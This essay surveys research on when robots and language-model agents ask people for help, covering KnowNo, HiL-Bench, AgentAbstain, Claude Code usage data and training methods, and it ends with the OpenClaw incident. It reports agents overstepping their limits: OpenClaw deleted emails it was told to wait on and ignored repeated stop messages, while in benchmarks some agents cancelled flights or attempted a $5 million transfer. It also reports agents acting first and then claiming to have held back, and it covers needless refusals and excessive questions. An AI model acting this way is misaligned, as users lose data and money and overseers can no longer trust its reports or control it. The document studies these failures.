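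Biswas and Veloso (2016) report in *The 1,000-km Challenge* that four CoBots covered 1,006 kilometres between May 2011 and November 2014, in 3,199 deployments totalling 1,280 hours. In more than 93 per cent of the deployments, no operator had to correct a robot's estimate of its position. These figures show how well the robots navigated, but they don't measure how willing people were to press buttons for them.

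Later robots need less of this help. In *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators*, by Arlt, Reister and colleagues, the robot works out whether it can take the lift alone and asks people only when it can't.

### KnowNo

If a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, the robot may misunderstand which one the person wants. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) designed KnowNo to decide when such a robot should ask.

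A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score. Using the probability of the whole sentence as the score would favour short sentences. If every word had a probability of 0.9, a five-word step would score 0.59 and a ten-word step 0.35, even if both were equally sensible.

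These scores may be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one:

1. Collect past cases and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. Record the score that the model gave to the right option.
3. Set a threshold that most of these scores reach.
4. In a new case, keep every option that scores at least as high as the threshold.
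5. Act if exactly one option remains, and otherwise ask.

With 99 past cases and a target of 85 per cent, the threshold is the 15th lowest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest 15 places.

Say the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30, and two other options 0.10 and 0.05, both bowls remain and the robot asks which one to use. If one option scores 0.85, no other can reach 0.2, so the robot acts.

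The rule can give odd results in single cases. The robot asks for help when the options score 0.78 and 0.22, but acts when they score 0.45, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, because only one option remains. It is much less sure of its choice in the second case.

This is possible because the guarantee is an average. If the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, the kept options include the right one with at least 85 per cent probability, averaged over the new cases and the possible calibration sets. A robot could meet this target even if it always failed with one confusing kind of instruction, provided that kind made up 15 per cent of the total and the robot always succeeded with the rest. The target also counts every failure equally, whether the robot puts a toy doughnut in the wrong place or a metal bowl in the microwave.

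A designer who calibrates only once might get an unlucky set of cases. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which gives them a 99 per cent chance of drawing a set that meets the target. By their formula, a target of 85 per cent requires aiming for about 89 per cent.

Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If each of three steps independently succeeds 85 per cent of the time, all three succeed only 61 per cent of the time. KnowNo therefore gives each past task the lowest score that any of its correct steps received, and calibrates on these task scores so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

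It no longer holds if the robot moves to a home where people give different kinds of instructions. It also assumes that the description given to the language model includes all the relevant objects, that the arm can carry out the chosen step, and that the person always answers correctly. Labelling 400 cases for calibration took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, and a designer might have to repeat this in a new setting.

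Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a chosen level. They set that level so both methods would plan equally well. One robot sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and another worked in an office kitchen.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request for help |
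|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for planning, but the kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. The robots also asked for help very often, but Ren and colleagues had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot would probably ask less often in ordinary use.

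The language model in these tests was Google's PaLM 2, which is long out of date. Replacing it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters, raised the share of kitchen tasks in which the robot asked for help from 67 to 86 per cent, but planning success stayed at 87 per cent. A worse model makes the robot ask more, while the guarantee stays the same. A better model should reduce the number of questions, but not to zero. In one simulated task, the robot was told to put a block next to a bowl, and no model could reliably guess which side the person preferred.

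### Wording the request

KnowNo turns the remaining options into a question, so the person knows what the robot is choosing between. A robot that needs a physical object has to describe it to someone who may have just walked in. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), Tellex, Knepper and colleagues had robots choose their words by modelling how a listener would interpret them. *Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help* (2015), by Knepper, Tellex and colleagues, gives the example "Please give me the white table leg that is on the black table."

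Suppose a room has four table legs, two of them white, and only one of the white ones is on the black table. Someone who hears "Please give me a table leg" has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right one. Adding "white" raises the chance to 1 in 2, and adding the location makes the right choice certain. "Help me" would be shorter, but the person would have to work out what had gone wrong. In a user study, Tellex and colleagues found that people helped more effectively when the robot chose its words this way than when it used a fixed request.

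How a robot asks also affects whether people help. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which people were more willing to help robots that asked politely, gave a reason or said the matter was urgent. One of these studies found that people rated robots that asked for help as more usable, so asking need not make a robot look incompetent. But people who had seen a robot fail were less likely to help it.

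### Who helps, and how often

Nanavati and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 140 people worked in a virtual office on a computer screen. They went from room to room doing maintenance jobs, usually with a time limit, and a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Out of 1,260 requests, they helped properly with 29.3 per cent, declined 21.3 per cent and ignored 45.3 per cent. The rest ended in mistakes or incomplete help. At that rate, a robot would have to ask between three and four times, on average, for each success.

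They fitted a formula to the results:

chance of helping = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.9b − 8.6bρ.

Here h is how helpful the person is by nature, with an average of 0. The person's busyness b runs from 0 for free time to 1 for no time to spare, and ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. For a person of average helpfulness, the formula gives:

| | Robot asks at 1 in 5 encounters | Robot asks every time |
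|---|---|---|
| Free time (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Fairly busy (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Very busy (b = 1/3) | 7% | 1% |

In Rosenthal and Veloso's survey, people said that being asked often would make them less willing to help. In the experiment, repeated requests reduced willingness only when people were busy, although the effect of frequency in the raw data was less regular than the formula suggests.

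Individual differences were at least as important. During free time, a person one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 92 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a person one standard deviation less helpful than average. Some participants felt sorry for the robot, while others thought it should already know the building.

In a second experiment with 100 people, a robot used the formula and learned how helpful each person was as it went. In 20 encounters, it asked an average of 7.8 times and got help 3.8 times. A version that ignored individual differences asked 9.6 times and got help 3.3 times, and participants found it more awkward. A version that ignored how busy people were asked 10.4 times and got help 3.5 times.

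The participants were paid volunteers with nobody else in the virtual office, and a robot on a screen is easier to ignore than one blocking the corridor. The exact percentages may therefore differ in a real building, but busyness and individual differences probably matter there too.

A robot that learns who is helpful will keep going back to the same people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could burden women in particular, because studies have found that women tend to be more helpful, or that others expect them to be. They suggest adding a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly. The robot would then get somewhat less help but spread the work more fairly.

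## Do language-model agents stop and ask?

The mail robot in Nanavati and colleagues' experiment had to interrupt people who had their own work to do, but a language-model agent that writes software or books travel can usually ask the person who gave it the task. Many products let it do so. The hard part is noticing when to ask, which two benchmarks from 2026 test. In one, the agent can get hidden facts only by asking. In the other, small changes turn a reasonable task into one the agent should not carry out.

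### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks that leading models could already do and put three to five gaps in each task's instructions and supporting material. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. Half the tasks involve changing real software, and half involve writing a database query. Of the gaps, 42 per cent are necessary facts that are missing, such as the time that counts as "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36 per cent are ambiguities, such as "early days of the platform", and 22 per cent are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

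An agent usually has to start work before it can find the gaps. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database instructions but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

Reviewers also rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries, so guessing should not work. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5 per cent of the time without asking and at least one model solved it about 90 per cent of the time when given all the facts. Low scores should therefore mostly reflect a failure to ask rather than a lack of skill.

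In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, agents ask for help through a tool called ask_human. The mentor who answers is another language model, Llama 3.3, which has a list of the task's gaps. If a question targets one of those gaps, the mentor supplies the missing fact. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve only one gap, and a vague question resolves none. The agents' instructions mention a knowledgeable human collaborator and tell them to ask about anything they can't find out themselves, so an agent that never asked had ignored an explicit instruction.

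### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two numbers. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. Suppose it asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 8 per cent. The ordinary average of the two is 44 per cent, but Ask-F1 is only 14.5 per cent because it is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number.

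However, Ask-F1 penalises a missed gap and a wasted question equally. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks two questions, and each resolves a gap. Another asks eight and resolves all four. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67 per cent, but only the second agent can finish the task. With the numbers from the first section, its six extra questions reduce the payoff by 12, while getting the task wrong rather than right reduces it by 60.

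### What happened when the models had to ask

Each model had three attempts at each task, and Trinh and colleagues counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
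| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The best scores given here, 39.3 and 9.4 per cent, come from the paper's table, but its text gives 38 and 12 per cent.

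These falls are large partly because an agent that misses a single gap fails the whole task. If an agent has a 61 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, it resolves all four in 14 per cent of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36 per cent of the time. The three-attempt figure is close to Claude's actual result on the database tasks. With a 90 per cent chance for each gap, it would be 96 per cent. The independence assumption is crude, though. For GPT-5.4 on the same tasks, it predicts less than 1 per cent, while the actual result was 17.3 per cent, perhaps because some tasks have only easy gaps.

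### How the models failed

The two GPT models rarely asked questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task. Each task had about four gaps, so it could have resolved at most about a quarter of them. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.7 questions. When one task called for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 ignored the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it built its query on a column called economic_resilience, even though the documentation stated that this column did not exist in the database.

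Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad, but only 2.7 per software task. Claude asked between four and five questions per task in both domains, but its questions were much less accurate on software tasks than on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fall back on common programming habits in software tasks, while the gaps in a specialized database are easier to recognize.

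They also describe Claude as a model that detects uncertainty but doesn't act on it. In 9 of the 20 failures (45 per cent) where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. These failures all came from database runs in which it had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the count was 8 out of 20, against 12 out of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 out of 35 for Gemini. These numbers are too small to show that submitting anyway is particular to Claude, which was also the only model that said outright that a task was impossible. The differences in how often the models asked are much better supported.

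### AgentAbstain

Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent proceeds when it has no reason to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both stopping and proceeding with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change to the instructions, the environment or the available tools, which makes it wrong to proceed in one of them. In one example, the agent must write a briefing from a policy document after confirming that the approved version is from 2024. The file's own data gives 2024, but the official registry gives 2025.

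In the altered task, the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. Stopping without an explanation doesn't count. A program checks the log for actions the agent should not have taken, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message is a refusal or a question. For tasks that only require a report, GPT-5.4 alone decides.

The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts passes every normal task and fails every altered one, and an agent that always refuses does the reverse, so both score 0. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p passes both tasks with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent.

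Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. Thirteen models scored below 50 per cent, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 33. On average, the models passed 80.6 per cent of the normal tasks but 59.1 per cent of the altered ones.

Failure rates on the normal tasks also put an upper limit on needless refusal, since an agent can fail by getting lost in a long series of steps as well as by refusing. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 23.5 per cent of these tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 9.5 per cent. On the altered tasks, where the agent should hold back, Claude failed 21 per cent and Gemini 34.6 per cent. Claude was the only model that did better on the altered tasks than on the normal ones.

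Whether Claude or Gemini is preferable depends on how common unsuitable tasks are. Under the first section's payoffs, a right action scores 10, a wrong one −50 and a refusal 0. This comparison counts every failure on a normal task as a refusal and every failure on an unsuitable task as a wrong action, which is somewhat harsh. If half of all tasks are unsuitable, as in the benchmark, Claude averages −1.4 per task and Gemini −4.1. If only 1 in 100 is unsuitable, Claude averages 7.5 and Gemini 8.8.

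Average paired accuracy was 67 per cent when a necessary tool was missing but 28 per cent when two pieces of evidence conflicted. On tasks where the problem emerged only while the agent was working, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools and carried on in 74 per cent of failures. The information was in the text the agent had just read, whereas in CoinRun the agent's network seems to have held no information about the coin.

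The stakes made little difference to how often models held back, although the calculation in the first section implies that they should matter. Models correctly held back in 58.5 per cent of the altered tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8 per cent of those that only required a report.

### Cancelling first, objecting afterwards

One task is to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. In the altered version, the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. A careful agent would check that it could make the new booking before cancelling the old one. Seven models cancelled the flight and only then raised the contradiction, which would leave a real traveller without a flight.

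Liu and colleagues call it post-hoc abstention when an agent does the damage and then claims to have held back. Like the agent in Heaven or Hell, it finds out too late for the knowledge to help. They counted 115 cases, or 2.6 per cent of all runs on altered tasks. In another 19.7 per cent of runs, the agent went ahead without objecting, and in 17.8 per cent it took no forbidden action but never clearly refused or asked. It held back correctly in the remaining 59.9 per cent.

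Post-hoc abstention is rarer than silently going ahead, but it is harder to catch. A judge who read only the final messages would have counted all 115 cases as proper refusals, while the check on the agents' actions caught 98 of them. Post-hoc abstention was much more common in some models than in others. On altered tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1 per cent of runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.6 per cent.

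The models sometimes avoided causing harm only by luck. For example, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, but it failed because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

### Does skill bring restraint?

Liu and colleagues conclude that improving models' performance on tasks will not by itself make them stop when they should. For each model, they calculated the correlation between passing the normal task in a pair and passing the altered one, which requires holding back. The correlations averaged −0.10, so a model was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back when it could do the normal task in the pair.

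This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the score on normal tasks reflects willingness to act as well as skill. If a model is quick to act on some kinds of task, it will pass more of the normal versions and fail more of the altered ones. That pushes the correlation below zero even if skill helps the model recognize problems. The correlation also compares different tasks within one model, while the conclusion is about what happens as models improve.

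Comparing successive models from the same developer is more informative, and the results are mixed. Newer Claude models correctly held back more often than older ones by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. Greater skill therefore neither guarantees nor prevents restraint, and developers' training choices probably matter more.

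### Artificial tests and newer models

HiL-Bench's mentor is unusually helpful in that it has every missing fact and responds immediately. But it gives no information if an agent raises a sensible point that isn't on its list of missing facts, whereas a colleague would probably answer. In a check against human judgments, Llama also rejected about 9 per cent of valid questions. Trinh and colleagues removed every gap that an agent could reasonably fill by guessing, so failing to ask does more damage in HiL-Bench than in ordinary work, where a sensible default is often good enough.

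A language model generated AgentAbstain's tasks and environments. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94 to 98 per cent of them well designed. Each model tried each task only once, so the result on any one pair could easily be due to chance. HiL-Bench counts the best of three attempts, so a user who gets only one attempt would see a lower success rate.

The models in both studies are also out of date. In a longer ranking by Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 29 per cent of all HiL-Bench tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27 per cent. On Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 66.9 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.3. The leaderboard doesn't name the measure, but it is probably also the share of tasks solved, which an earlier edition's scores match.

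That would be a huge improvement in about six months. Developers may have trained their models to ask, since Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* advertises that the model "asks for input when needed", and Trinh and colleagues showed that a smaller model could learn to ask better. Scale requires that a developer's models not have seen the questions before they enter the ranking, but this is hard to guarantee because 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Better asking also need not be near-perfect, since by the rough calculation above an agent that misses one gap in five can solve 80 per cent of four-gap tasks in three attempts.

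So the claim that leading models hardly ever ask no longer seems true, at least when their instructions tell them that someone is available. Liu and colleagues tested neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5.5, so it is less clear whether newer models have also become better at holding back.

### Questions in Claude Code

Neither benchmark shows how often agents ask in everyday work, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. For each turn (the work between a user message and the next stop), it recorded whether Claude had stopped to ask for clarification or the user had interrupted. Claude itself rated each task's complexity and classified the reasons for stopping. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading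 the sessions to check these ratings, but they compared the classifications with internal data where they could.

Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary of the study by the software vendor Cosmic, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked a question in 16.4 per cent of turns and the user interrupted in 7.1 per cent.

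| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Under the first section's categories, requests for a decision are the largest group, and requests for permission make up only about a tenth. The vague and incomplete requests that HiL-Bench focuses on make up about an eighth.

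Anthropic takes the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude works out a plan with the user before changing anything, could also affect the numbers.

Claude may ask more often on complex tasks only because they probably take more steps and so offer more opportunities to ask. An agent that stopped at random on 1 per cent of its steps would ask in 7.7 per cent of turns with 8 steps and in 16.5 per cent of turns with 18 steps, even if it had no sense of its own uncertainty. Claude's questions did increase faster with complexity than users' interruptions did, but this is weak evidence against this explanation, since users may not be watching throughout a long turn.

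The study also can't measure anything like recall, because nobody knows how many questions Claude should have asked. The interruptions give a hint, since 32 per cent of them, the largest share, were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. If the share is similar on the most complex tasks, users interrupted for this reason in about 2 per cent of turns there. That figure may include corrections of mistakes that a question wouldn't have prevented, and it leaves out wrong assumptions that users didn't notice in time to interrupt.

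## Training language-model agents to ask

Language models often guess because the usual ways of training and testing them reward guessing. Trinh and colleagues point out that most coding benchmarks give complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked. Developers who train models on people's judgments usually reward each reply separately. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this discourages questions, because a question leaves the user without an answer for that turn.

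Suppose a user wants a program that splits a text file into words but doesn't say what to do with punctuation and capital letters. The model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing all the user's preferences. If a correct program scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, guessing scores 0.2 on average and asking scores 0. If the score came at the end of the conversation, asking first could score close to 1.

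### Setting the reward

A simple reward shows what designers have to balance. An agent notices a detail that may be missing from its instructions. Resolving a real gap earns 1, each question costs c, and a wrong silent guess costs k. Let p be the probability that the gap is real, and assume that a silent guess about a real gap is always wrong. By the threshold from the first section, with a gain of 1 and a loss of k, the agent should ask when

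p > c / (1 + k).

| Cost of a question, c | Cost of a wrong guess, k | Ask when the chance of a gap exceeds | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | – | Never to ask |
| 0 | 5 | 0% | To ask at the slightest doubt |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% | To ask only about likely gaps |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3% | To ask about unlikely gaps too |

The last row uses the first section's payoffs divided by 10. If those payoffs reflect what the user actually gains and loses, the agent in that row asks when it should, and the agent in the row above asks too rarely.

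Training with a simulated user can also set the wrong threshold. If a real person gives a useful answer only half the time, questions resolve half as many gaps, and the threshold in the last row should rise to 6.7 per cent. An agent trained with a simulated user who always answers would still ask at 3.3 per cent.

### Paying for useful questions

In the HiL-Bench training experiment, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Ask-F1, their measure of how well an agent asks, gives a single score at the end of a task, which is little for a model to learn from. They therefore split it into a reward for each question and a final bonus:

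reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × irrelevant or repeated questions + share of gaps resolved.

On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks four useful questions earns 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. An agent that never asks earns 0, and one that needs 50 questions to resolve all four gaps earns 2.2 − 4.6 = −2.4. Resolving one more gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of resolving one. The reward includes no penalty for a wrong guess. To discourage silence, Trinh and colleagues set the final bonus to 0 if the agent finds no gaps, but the share of gaps resolved is already 0 in that case.

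They trained separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested on 30 new tasks of each kind.

| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | After training on the other kind | After training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| | Solved in three attempts | 11% | – | 24% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| | Solved in three attempts | 1% | – | 7% |

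The model solved more tasks even though the reward does not depend on solving them. But there were only 30 test tasks of each kind, so the gains amount to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned "to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it". A simpler habit could also explain much of the transfer. Every task in both domains has three to five gaps, and the same Llama model answers the questions. A model that learned to ask roughly four specific questions per task, in wording that Llama accepts, would improve in both domains. Precision rose along with recall, so the model did not simply ask more questions. But the experiment included no tasks with complete instructions, so it can't show whether the model would refrain from asking when nothing was missing.

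Agents can also score much higher on HiL-Bench without any training. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions of existing coding products and gave them an extra tool for asking questions. One set of instructions told the agent that it must ask and would fail otherwise. With these instructions, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 53 per cent of tasks, up from 7 per cent, and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. Claude Code improved only from 3 to 15 per cent with the best instructions the researchers found for it.

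Some of the instructions also forbade agents to rely on answers that the existing code only implied. This rule suits HiL-Bench, where every task has gaps and the code never contains the answers. In ordinary work, it would make an agent ask about many things it could have worked out. A high score on HiL-Bench may therefore partly reflect a readiness to ask that would be excessive in ordinary work.

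### Learning from failed attempts

Trinh and colleagues' reward requires a list of the gaps in every task, which developers rarely have. In *R2V Agent*, Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) instead train their learner, a small language model with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on failures. Its mentor is a larger, more expensive model.

They finish training the small model first and then record how it does on its own. From these records, a separate small network called a router learns to estimate q, the probability that the small model will fail the task if it continues alone. The router's inputs include the small model's confidence, the differences between five actions it proposes, and scores from a simple program that checks those actions. At each step, the agent calls the larger model when

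q > (price of the larger model − price of the small model) / penalty for failure.

If the prices are 50 and 1 and the penalty is 490, the threshold is 10 per cent.

| Tasks | Solved by small model alone | Solved with router | Steps given to larger model | Solved by larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 91.9% | 94.3% | 0.6% | 98.8% |
| Text-based household tasks | 64.6% | 98.2% | 41.7% | 98.7% |
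| Command-line work | 81.1% | 93.3% | 33.9% | 98.1% |

On the household tasks, the router matched the larger model almost exactly while using it for fewer than half the steps. On programming, it made up only about a third of the difference between the small model and the larger one. A rule based on the small model's confidence alone never called for help on the household tasks, so it solved no more of them than the small model did. This fits the evidence from CoinRun that an agent can be confident and wrong.

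The training labels are crude because they mark every step of a failed attempt, even the good ones, as a warning sign. Like Chow's rule, the formula does not account for the mentor's errors. That does little harm with a mentor that solves 98 per cent of tasks, but could do more with a less reliable one. The results are also weak evidence about asking people for help, since anyone who had to handle 42 per cent of the steps might prefer to do the whole task.

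### Trying every option

A record of a failed attempt doesn't reveal whether asking would have saved it. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tried to find out by replaying decisions. They saved 1,036 decision points from agents at work in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools. From each point, they made the agent take every available kind of action in turn: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. After that one turn, the agent finished the task in its usual way. Liu and colleagues scored each of the 3,115 outcomes as

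task success − cost of the interaction − critical errors,

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization.

They then trained a controller, SURE-Act, to predict these outcomes and choose the kind of action for the agent. Training also penalized the controller for ranking two actions in the wrong order, because a small prediction error can change which action looks best. When the controller makes the same choice three times in a row, it hands control back to the agent for the rest of the task.

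SURE-Act raised the average ToolSandbox score on 89 families of tasks that were new to its controller by 0.058 for an agent with 4 billion parameters, 0.022 for one with 8 billion and 0.025 for one with 14 billion. The confidence intervals for the first two include zero. In a separate comparison, SURE-Act scored about 0.45 and rules adapted from two other methods about 0.30. But those rules overrode the agent at every decision, and SURE-Act itself lowered the score by 0.071 when it ran without the hand-back rule and intervened at 93 per cent of decisions. Liu and colleagues also could not establish that SURE-Act did better than a fixed schedule of actions with a similar number of interventions.

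The controller did not learn when to ask. It chose to ask the user in only 0.36 per cent of decisions. Liu and colleagues also built 24 pairs of situations. In one version of each pair the missing fact was in the environment, and in the other only the user knew it. The controller ranked looking the fact up above asking in both versions, so it got none of the pairs right. Critical errors also increased, and Liu and colleagues say the higher scores are not evidence of greater safety.

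One reason may be that the labels were unreliable. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Each label came from a single attempt, and an agent can often succeed after a bad turn or fail after a good one.

On a second benchmark, the controller went to the opposite extreme and handed the task off at all 6,771 decisions. Liu and colleagues traced this to their own scoring. To save time, they had stopped each attempt after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark gives 0 to any attempt that doesn't end naturally. Handing off ended the attempt immediately, so it was the only action that could score above 0.

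### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu and colleagues also reward an action for what follows it, but they apply this to conversations. For each possible reply, their program simulates the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a particular goal. It then scores the conversation as

success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity,

and averages the scores over several simulated futures. The penalty for length is at most 1, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

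The word-splitting program is based on one of their examples. A model that judged immediate helpfulness preferred a reply whose program removed common words without the user's permission. A test of whether the program worked gave 0 to both that reply and a clarifying question. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the question earned a much higher reward.

Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and compared it with an untrained copy instructed to ask questions. One trained version solved 16.5 per cent of maths problems, against 12.5 per cent for the untrained copy, and 13 per cent of programming problems, against 11 per cent. Ratings for interactivity rose much more, by an average of 46 per cent, but this is less surprising because training directly rewarded interactivity.

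There is also evidence that training made the model ask more often even when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues took a version trained on programming conversations and tested it on ordinary questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training, but also on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent. If missing an ambiguity is as bad as asking needlessly, the training helps only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. With the first section's payoffs, missing an ambiguity is 29 times as bad, and the training helps when more than about 2 per cent are ambiguous.

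Of these four projects, only CollabLLM includes a test with real users. Wu and colleagues asked 201 crowdworkers to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with instructions to ask, or the trained model. They report that the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent. People using it finished 10.4 per cent faster than those using the original model and 15.6 per cent faster than those using the instructed one. By these figures, instructing the original model to ask made people about 6 per cent slower. One participant complained that the instructed model asked the same questions "over and over". The trained model had a milder form of this fault, sometimes asking people to repeat information they had already given.

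This is good evidence that training can make questions more useful to people, at least for writing. But the task suits an assistant that asks questions, because the writer usually knows what she wants to say and in what tone. Participants also had to continue for at least eight turns, so answering a question took up a turn they needed to take anyway. Someone who wanted a quick answer might have found the same question annoying. The conversations averaged about half an hour, too short to show whether people would still answer carefully after weeks of such questions.

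## Confirmation prompts: a deleted inbox and Claude Code

The volunteers who tested CollabLLM answered an assistant's questions for about half an hour. Someone who works with a programming agent all day may have to respond to hundreds of confirmation prompts, which are requests for permission to take an action, usually approved with a single click. This safeguard fails if the agent acts without asking or the person approves without reading.

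### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on a user's computer and manage their email. She told it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her approval.

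Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a blog about AI, describes the screenshot Yue posted. The agent was deleting all emails from before a certain date, except those on a list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked it from her phone what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on until she ran to her computer and shut down the programs.

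Yue had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, but her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version so that it can continue, a process called compaction. According to Yue, the shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

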